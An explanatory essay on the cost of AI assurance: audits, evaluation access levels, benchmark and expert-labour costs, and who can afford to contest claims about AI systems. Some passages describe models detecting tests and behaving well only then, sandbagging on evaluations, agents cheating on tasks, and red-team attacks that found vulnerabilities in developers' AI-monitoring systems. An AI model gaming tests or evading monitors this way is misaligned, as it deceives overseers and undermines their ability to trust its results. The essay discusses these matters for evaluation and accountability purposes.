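# How the cost of AI assurance shapes who can contest powerful AI systems

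## What AI assurance is and what it takes to contest a claim

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that a claim about an artificial intelligence system is true, so that people who did not build the system can rely on it. The claim can be narrow (a hiring tool treats men and women alike) or broad (a general-purpose model will not help anyone make a weapon). The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the aim as "justified confidence" that a system works in its setting as claimed. The same methods can show that a claim is false, but whether they do depends on who can use them, which requires computing, expert labour, test material and access to the system.

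Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model does or can do. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, described a range of them in the Lawfare podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024). At one end is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as a history exam, whose scores people can compare across models. At the other end, an expert spends ten hours with the system, trying whatever seems worth trying. In an audit, someone other than the team responsible assesses a system or a company against stated claims or standards, and may also examine governance and staff practice. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses.

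Specialists do not use these words consistently. Jones found that some treat audits as a kind of evaluation, while others treat evaluations as a kind of audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put both under "assessment". This inconsistency matters to anyone who reads that a product has passed an audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them, and warned that claims of having passed an audit are hard to verify.

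### Who does the testing

A developer, the company that builds a model, can test it with its own staff (a first-party audit) or hire a firm to test it (a second-party audit). Independent outsiders may also test it (a third-party audit). In the Marketplace interview *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock explained the trade-offs between the three. In-house testers could in theory do an excellent job, but they do not tell the public what they find. Hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Independent auditors do publish their findings, but they have the least access to the system.

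Two audits by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms both for clients and on its own initiative, show that a hired auditor's work does not always become public. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, software that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, and published the audit in 2021. The other audit examined a national system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. Eticas found that the system largely detected poverty and delivered its report in March 2020, but the report was never published. According to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the unpublished audit was the more alarming of the two.

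Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own systems, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the usual comparison with companies auditing their own accounts. But a legally independent evaluator can also depend on the developer's goodwill for future work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluators typically get to work on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) because the developer has opted in or is paying. This is true even of embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

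### Three levels of access

What a tester can learn about a model depends heavily on how much of it they can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrowed three terms from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

A tester with black-box access sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. Masakhane, an African research community, worked this way when it ran its Uhura benchmark on OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Masakhane used the companies' commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI.

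Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly the probability it gives to each possible next word. A red-teamer can use these probabilities to see whether a change of wording is moving the model towards a forbidden answer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) gives the example of pymetrics, a company whose software screens job candidates. Its auditors had grey-box access, and the company cooperated with the audit.

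White-box access is full access to a model. A tester can inspect its weights (the numbers set by training), observe its internal activity as it runs, and fine-tune it, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. A tester with white-box access may still depend on others for computing power. The South African company Lelapa AI had full access to InkubaLM, a language model it had trained itself, but benchmarked it on eight processors that it used through free credits from Microsoft.

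Casper and colleagues add a category that cuts across these levels, called "outside-the-box" access. It covers material about how a company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results. A tester who has the weights but not this material may see that a model fails without knowing why.

A party's access depends on its place in the supply chain. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of investigations after something has gone wrong, the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner. The typical grey-box investigator is a business that uses someone else's model and holds its own logs and prompts (Casper and colleagues use "grey" somewhat differently). A regulator who arrives after the fact typically starts with black-box access and needs the owner's cooperation to get more. Evaluators' time is also limited.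 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user.

Ordinary black-box access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum an auditor needs because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, whereas documents might not match how the system behaves.

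### What counts as contesting a system

Here, contesting a system means producing evidence good enough to persuade a regulator, a court, a buyer or the public. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* treats accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability and regulation. A challenger, meaning anyone outside the developer who tries to show that a claim about its system is wrong, needs every link to hold. The unpublished child-welfare audit had sound access and a serious finding, but the finding did not lead to consequences.

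How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. If a company says that its model never gives out a certain kind of instruction, one reproducible output refutes it. If the company says that the model errs in 2% of cases, a challenger needs many runs (each a single attempt by the model at one task) to show that the true rate is 5%. Results also become outdated. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding tied to a particular version, setting and use, with a fresh review when the model changes. This is sound method, but a challenger who has paid for a test may have to pay again after the next update.

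Adan and colleagues list what an evaluation needs: computing, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring tests, and the money and agreements that keep all this available over time. The developer of a frontier model already has nearly all of it, while others start with much less.

| Party | What it starts with | What it usually has to get from others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for comparison | The model, logs, training records, computing, specialist staff | Credibility with outsiders |
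| State agencies | Legal powers in some places, early access by invitation in others | Technical expertise, cooperation for anything beyond outputs |
| Academics | Methods, freedom to publish | Computing, credits, deeper access |
| Civil society groups | Knowledge of affected communities, a public voice | Access, technical staff, money |
| Journalists | An audience, sources | A testing budget, technical help |
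| Litigants | The chance of a court order | Experts to carry out the examination |
| Rival firms | Their own computing, staff and test tools | A reputation for neutrality, permission to go beyond the public product |
| Affected people | First-hand knowledge of what the system did | Almost everything else |

Other assets in the table can sometimes substitute for money. In Argentina, two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations in 2022 documented searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the system lost its legal basis when a court found it unconstitutional. Amnesty International had no such order when it tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that matches people's records across databases in the Indian state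 of Telangana. Amnesty could not get access to the software, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who report both cases, stress that Amnesty is a well-resourced organisation.

Among potential challengers, rival firms have the most computing power and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, but they did so by mutual agreement, which is quite different from a hostile test. Businesses that buy AI have logs of what the system did for them, but Kalkar and colleagues find that they rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test it properly in their own setting.

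### How cost entered the argument

In March 2024, a report by the US agency NTIA described in some detail the complaint that outsiders lack the means to test AI. NTIA had asked for comments in April 2023 and received more than 1,440. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), a chapter of the report, records commenters' view that too few people could evaluate AI systems, and that poor access to data and computing, inadequate funding and incomplete standards were further barriers. Some commenters also feared that auditors would become captive to the companies that hire them.

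Another chapter, *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), is more specific about where the missing resources were. The largest companies and some elite universities had the computing power. Red-teaming talent was inside private AI laboratories, a point NTIA took from Anthropic's own comment. Many would-be evaluators lacked the test data to check whether a system discriminates. NTIA favoured federal help with access, training, research, prizes, datasets and computing, and wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate. It also saw a trade-off in strict independence rules for auditors, which would shrink an already small supply and could raise the price.

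The agency's account relied mostly on what interested parties had told it and did not list costs. Two years later, the EvalEval Coalition, which works on AI evaluation, published cost figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 29, 2026). The article collects the costs of well-known benchmarks, some of them thousands of dollars for a single run, and states that "Eval cost is now an accountability barrier." It argues that academic groups, public AI safety institutes and journalists trying to test frontier agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) now run out of budget before they run into a technical obstacle, and that whoever can pay "gets to write the leaderboard".

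The prices in the article are well documented. The statement about who gives up is less so, because the coalition gives no count of evaluators who dropped a test for lack of money. The coalition was also arguing for its own remedy, a common format for sharing results so that fewer people pay for the same test twice.

### Three claims to test

The thesis that the cost of AI assurance shapes who can contest powerful AI systems has three parts: assurance is expensive, the expense determines who does it, and who does it determines what gets challenged. Each part could be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

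Whether an expense is prohibitive depends on the budget, and a sum that a developer would not notice can end a university project. Galdon Clavell and Magaard dispute most plainly the view that cost limits independent auditing. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in a decade, against 234 documented public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Their own engagements there were small and cheap, and they conclude that the gap is explained by "neither technical impossibility nor cost". In their view, the gap exists because nobody with leverage requires audits and funds them. They acknowledge that the work is cheap for them because they learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. Their cases are also mostly deployed public services,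 while the EvalEval figures concern benchmarks for advanced models, so both may well be right about their own subject.

Outsiders who have money but still can't get access are evidence against the second claim, that expense decides who does assurance. Amnesty's experience in Telangana is one such case. Kalkar and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns because they hold the data, the logs and the model. Hardware isn't always the obstacle either. One of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African institutions still didn't design the evaluation or do the analysis, because they lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

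Across the twelve projects, teams that controlled the design but not the computing, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. Only two teams reached a high level of independence, one with a foundation grant and the other with its own hardware and some rented computing. Adan and colleagues concede that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

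Their best evidence that the tester's identity shapes what gets challenged is a 2025 exercise in which national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, the only risks drawn from African settings among the three multilingual safety projects in the study. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the scoring tools were theirs. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the scoring errors had the least control over the tools, though the records cannot show that this caused the errors. The records also do not show that poverty explains the division of labour, since Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in any of the network's three published exercises.

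## What it costs to run the tests

Companies that sell access to a language model usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Testers normally pay the same way, and their bill follows a formula:

*cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + hardware*

The part in brackets is the price of a single run. Input tokens are the text the model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Output tokens usually cost more. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, then its newest large model.

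Repeats are the number of times the model attempts each task. A configuration is one combination of a model, its settings and its scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to work in so that it can act as an agent. Grading costs almost nothing if a program can compare answers with a key, but some tests need a second model or a human expert to judge them. Hardware means the computers a tester has to rent to run a model whose weights are public or to give an agent a machine to work on.

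Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, publishes enough detail to show what makes up the cost of testing a model. Its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a bill of $3,013.30 for running nine tests at the highest effort setting. The model wrote 42 million tokens, which at $50 per million comes to $2,100, or about 70% of the bill. Most of the rest was presumably charges for input tokens.

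### What changed when tests moved to agents

In a question set, the model reads a short prompt and gives one answer. An agent works in steps, and at each step it typically rereads the whole record of the task. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the input for that run would cost $25.50.

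Developers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text that the model has already read and charging less when it comes up again. OpenAI's 90% discount would bring the cost in the example down to less than $4. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, cost $3.76 per task and would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut its price for cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. That saving implies that the model reread almost two million tokens in an average task.

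As tasks have grown larger, tests have used fewer of them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's current index includes 3,000 factual questions but only 40 physics problems and 91 office-work tasks. Each model attempts the physics problems five times, and the factual questions and office-work tasks once. The index's nine tests total 6,252 runs per configuration, and nearly two thirds of those are plain questions.

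The same company's figures show how much the cost of testing the same model depends on the choice of tests. At the start of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76. By late October, on a new version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put them at $6.24 and $13.04, about three and a half times as much. In between, the company had replaced a set of science questions that the best models had mastered with simulated office projects that span several weeks of work and contain thousands of files. It then added more coding and science tasks for agents. The costs are weighted averages and the weights changed too, so they describe the mix of tests and not any particular task.

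There are also more configurations to test than before. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much it writes before it finishes. From the lowest setting to the highest, its output on the older index rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. A tester who wants to know how the model behaves at every setting has to pay for tests at all five, and pay again for each scaffold.

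Hardware accounts for most of the cost when the task is itself a computing job. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, spent more than $10,000 on six long runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents had four servers with high-end Nvidia processors throughout, and their experiments on these servers made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have cost much less.

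### What published evaluations have cost

The best-documented testing bill comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The costs are based on token prices from September 24, 2025, when a million output tokens cost $75 from Opus 4.1 and 40 cents from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

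The cost varied widely between benchmarks. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while running one on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, averaged more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on all their other tests together, and left that run out.

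Many accounts use "run" to mean either a single attempt or a complete trip through a benchmark. A complete trip is better called a pass. The most expensive pass that Hugging Face reports from the leaderboard cost $2,829 before caching discounts. It was on GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches and reasoning.

PaperBench costs more because each task is large. An agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model marks the results against 8,316 criteria. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, each paper took about $400 of tokens, or $8,000 for the set. Marking with o3-mini, a small model, added $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Renting a graphics processor for twelve hours per paper would add about $360 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour. The sum is close to the $9,500 that Hugging Face gives for a pass. Marking with o1 instead of o3-mini would have cost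 about $830 per paper, more than the agent cost.

MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions, a total of 1,800 hours of processor time, which costs $2,700. One pass with o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, bringing the total cost to about $5,500. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same tokens would cost $1,620, and the hardware would still cost $2,700. This is not a forecast, because a newer model might use far more or far fewer tokens.

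Question sets could be expensive too. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, put 30 models through 42 kinds of test for roughly $100,000 in total. Testing a single commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926. Researchers later found that a small fraction of HELM's computing would have ranked the models almost identically. Only part of that saving is possible with agent tests.

Hugging Face collected the prices for 2022 to 2025 in the table below. The 2026 prices come from Artificial Analysis and from The Decoder, a technology news site.

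| Test | Model | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| HELM: 42 kinds of language test | Commercial models of 2022 | $85 to $10,926 |
| MLE-Bench: 75 data-science competitions | o1-preview (2024) | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench: 20 papers to reproduce | o1 (2024) | About $9,500 |
| GAIA: questions that need web research | o3 (2025) | Up to $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web: 300 website tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | $1,577 |
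| Intelligence Index, earlier version | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | $3,013 |
| Intelligence Index, earlier version | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | $9,940 |

The last two rows are a better guide to current prices than the others, but both models already have successors. Prices also differ greatly among models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis found that ten of the highest-scoring configurations in October 2026 cost between $0.96 per task, for GPT-6.1 Terra, and $13.04, for Claude Fable 5.1.

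### Why one run proves little

Most of these bills covered only one attempt at each task, which makes the scores less precise than they look. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model solves half of the 50 tasks in one of the leaderboard's coding benchmarks, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% confidence range of roughly 36% to 64%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

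Running an agent on the same tasks again makes the estimate of its success rate less precise than running it on new tasks would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeats add information only about the mixed third. If the agent solves those tasks half the time, and the full set is meant to stand for a wider class of work, making eight attempts at each of 50 tasks instead of one would reduce the standard error from 7.1 percentage points to about 6.0. The same number of runs spread over 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5, but someone would have to write the other 350 tasks.

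However, repeating tests is the only way to measure consistency. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which an agent passed 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had the same 60% chance of passing every task, the second figure would have been below 2%. So the agent could do some tasks reliably, but much of the rest of its score came from luck. The 25% figure is probably more useful to a business that wants to let an agent handle refunds.

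Kapoor and colleagues knew that their leaderboard needed repeated runs but say that high costs forced them to rely on single runs for most of it. Running everything eight times would have raised the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of one agent on PaperBench would cost more than $75,000. Anthropic also limited spending to $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, so larger tests needed special approval.

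Better-funded testers repeat their runs, but only a few times. Artificial Analysis makes between one and five attempts at each task. METR makes six, for about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check whether the agent cheated. METR reports the length of task at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. It does not report a 99% figure, which it says would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Measuring that level of reliability would be the most useful, because few people would trust an important job to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but it is also among the most expensive measurements to make.

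### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Some claims are about events too rare for a normal test to catch. Suppose a developer says that its agent leaks a customer's card number in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in *n* runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

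A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a leak to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. Those runs would cost about $55,000 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run. They would cost about $187,000 at the October 2026 average for GPT-6 Astra at full effort, and about $391,000 at the average for Claude Fable 5.1. Short tasks would cost less and long ones more.

A system that meets the developer's claim can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the developer promised, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. After one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

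Refuting a badly wrong claim costs much less than proving a correct one. Suppose the agent leaks a card number once in 1,000 runs, ten times as often as the developer says. In 3,000 runs, which cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average, a challenger has an 80% chance of seeing at least two leaks. That would be strong evidence against the developer's claim, because two or more leaks would occur less than 4% of the time if the claim were true. Larger error rates cost even less to expose. If a company promises errors in 2% of cases and the true rate is 5%, about 200 runs, costing less than $400, will reveal the difference roughly four times out of five.

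All these figures assume that the test runs resemble real use and are independent of one another. They don't measure the risk from an attacker who searches for the one input that makes the system fail. They also leave out the cost of grading, in which a person or program checks all 30,000 records for a leak.

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI is getting cheaper quickly, but this may not help testers. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) explained that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But reasoning models also do better the more one spends on running them, so finding out what the newest models can do is expensive. Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. A new ability is expensive to detect when it first appears, but soon becomes cheap enough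 for a great many people to use. If nobody pays for the early tests, the ability may spread before anyone has prepared for it.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on three benchmarks covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. It found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once because a better score can require many more tokens. In the paper's example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

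Their estimate of the price fall is at or below the bottom of Cottier's range, and they give three reasons for the gap. They priced whole benchmarks, which accounts for the extra tokens newer models use. Their data begin in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early period. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Their figure for rising costs is weaker, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a pass stayed level or rose. They did not include the newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as "becoming prohibitively expensive".

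The same pattern continued in 2026, but faster. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that performance close to the best had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score for about 15% of the cost, less than eleven weeks after Astra's release. But newer models do not always cost less. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token, so the total cost was about the same.

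The price of a given level of ability falls over time, but the price of a particular model usually doesn't. A company that needs a good coding assistant can save 85% by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol, but a challenger who doubts a claim about GPT-6 Astra has to test that model, and its price may not fall. OpenAI did cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for an existing proprietary model in their data. Cheaper models still help with the parts of a test that any capable model can do, such as marking answers or playing the customer. They also make it cheaper to test the many products that run on them.

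### How much of the spending is waste

Much of the money spent on tests seems to be wasted, which is another reason to doubt that high prices shut people out. On eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the most expensive model Kapoor and colleagues ran was not among the best value for money. On GAIA, one agent with o3 scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171. Hugging Face also cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33, and attributes much of this variation to the scaffold. If a careful choice of scaffold can save that much, high prices may be less of an obstacle to challengers with little money.

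The savings are real, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kapoor and colleagues present the Online Mind2Web comparison as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed too, so the comparison cannot show how much the scaffold contributed. It also doesn't show that the cheaper agent was better, since a two-point difference is well within the error of a single pass through 300 tasks.

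The leaderboard's best-known finding has a similar problem. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason more gave an equal or lower score. Most of these scores came from single runs, and chance alone would produce about that result if extra reasoning made no difference. Small real gains could easily have gone undetected. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also modest by later standards, at 4,096 tokens of reasoning. On newer models, more effort clearly raises scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October 2026 index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04.

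Whether that extra $9 is wasted depends on what the tester wants to know. A buyer wants the cheapest agent that does the job, but a tester who must show that a model cannot do something dangerous needs its best performance. A poor score from a cheap configuration may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. This is why METR spends so freely. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR keeps its agents working until their performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it turns out to have needed. It can't know beforehand where the improvement will stop. METR (2026) acknowledges that scores on some tests are still rising at high levels of spending.

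So the possible savings depend on what a tester is trying to show. A challenger who wants to show that a model can do what its developer says it can't needs only one configuration that works, and it may well be a cheap one. The developer, or anyone else who wants to confirm that the model can't do it, has to keep paying for the expensive configurations, including those that turn out to add nothing.

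## Expert labour, secure handling and the price of one investigation

Token bills are the best-documented cost of testing AI, but people also have to write the tests, check them and measure how well human experts do on them. Testing an unreleased model also requires contracts and secure computers. Evaluators rarely publish what they pay for any of this, but in a 2026 study covered by The Decoder, METR assumed that skilled machine-learning work costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

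### Writing tasks and timing experts

Benchmarks that anyone can download soon become unreliable, because their questions and answers spread across the internet and into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. An evaluator who wants a trustworthy score has to write new tasks and keep them private. A task for an agent needs working software for the agent to use, a way to score the result and a trial by someone who didn't write it. In December 2023, METR offered outsiders a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested tasks.

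The work of checking is easy to underestimate. ExploitGym is a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit one particular weakness in a program. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that the weakness can't be exploited in 30–40% of the programs. A perfect agent would therefore score only 60–70%, and a tester who didn't know this might think the agent still had a lot to learn. Removing the impossible tasks is slow because an expert has to establish that each one is impossible.

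A model's score also means little unless evaluators know how hard the tasks are for people. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. At $150 an hour, those 568 hours would cost about $85,000, roughly twice the token bill for all 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR can compare every later model with the same attempts, so it doesn't have to pay experts again for each test.

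But as agents take on longer tasks, the human attempts have to get longer too. If each of the 71 attempts took a working month (160 hours) instead of a day, they would cost $1.7 million in total. There is no reason to expect experts' hourly rates to fall every year as token prices do.

METR has tried a cheaper way to estimate what the training speed-ups its agents had attempted would cost in human labour. It interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public project with the same goal, and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both estimates came to roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. The two interviews cost almost nothing, but METR stresses that the result is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work, and people find that effort the hardest to remember accurately.

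### Tests that a model can't recognise

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave for a customer. The clues are often simple, such as an invented company's inbox that holds only the emails the test scenario needs, or a folder of files that all date from the same minute.

To remove such clues, the evaluator has to build a more complete simulated environment, with irrelevant emails, old mistakes in the code and tools that respond as real ones would. Suppose an engineer can write a plain scenario in a day but needs two weeks for a convincing one. At METR's rate, 50 plain scenarios would cost $60,000 and 50 convincing ones $600,000. Records of real use would be even more realistic, but the developer holds them and they contain customers' private information.

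The evaluator then has to check whether the disguise worked, usually by reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may keep its suspicion out of the reasoning it writes down. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, so a tester with only a customer's access may be unable to rule it out, however good the scenarios are.

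### Specialists and their scarcity

Some tests need people with rarer skills. A biologist has to judge whether a model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because most software engineers can't tell a workable method from a plausible-sounding one. Security testing needs people who can think of attacks that the developer's staff have missed.

METR has carried out two such security tests inside developers. In one, announced in March 2026, a single staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, announced in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, the labour would cost about $18,000 for the first and $36,000 for the second, both less than a large agent benchmark can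 cost in tokens.

These sums are modest for useful findings, which suggests that people and permission are scarcer than money for wages. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone from METR who called independent evaluators "woefully under-resourced" and said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the tests that companies and governments requested. METR depends on donations and so has a reason to stress its needs, but such a backlog of requests would be unlikely if there were enough qualified people.

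### Getting in and keeping secrets

Neither METR nor Redwood could have secured those three weeks with money alone, because only the developer can let someone inside. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically get access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Large evaluators can reuse what they learned in earlier negotiations, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

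The terms can limit what an evaluator may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since their only evidence was Anthropic's internal report. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

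Developers have some reason to be careful about sharing secrets with evaluators. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

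One common protection is to make evaluators work at the developer's offices or on laptops the developer supplies and monitors. Another is to divide an audit so that no single person sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also borrow from company mergers the idea of a "clean team", a group that may read a rival's confidential papers but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. These protections take time and can keep evaluators from using their own tools.

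The evaluator also has secrets to protect. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them, and the private tasks lose their value. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to protect both sides by running the evaluation in a sealed-off part of a processor. They have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

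### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that ties these costs to what an audit can establish. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust from the company.

| Level | Time | Access | Auditors | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal scores; a few internal documents and interviews | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
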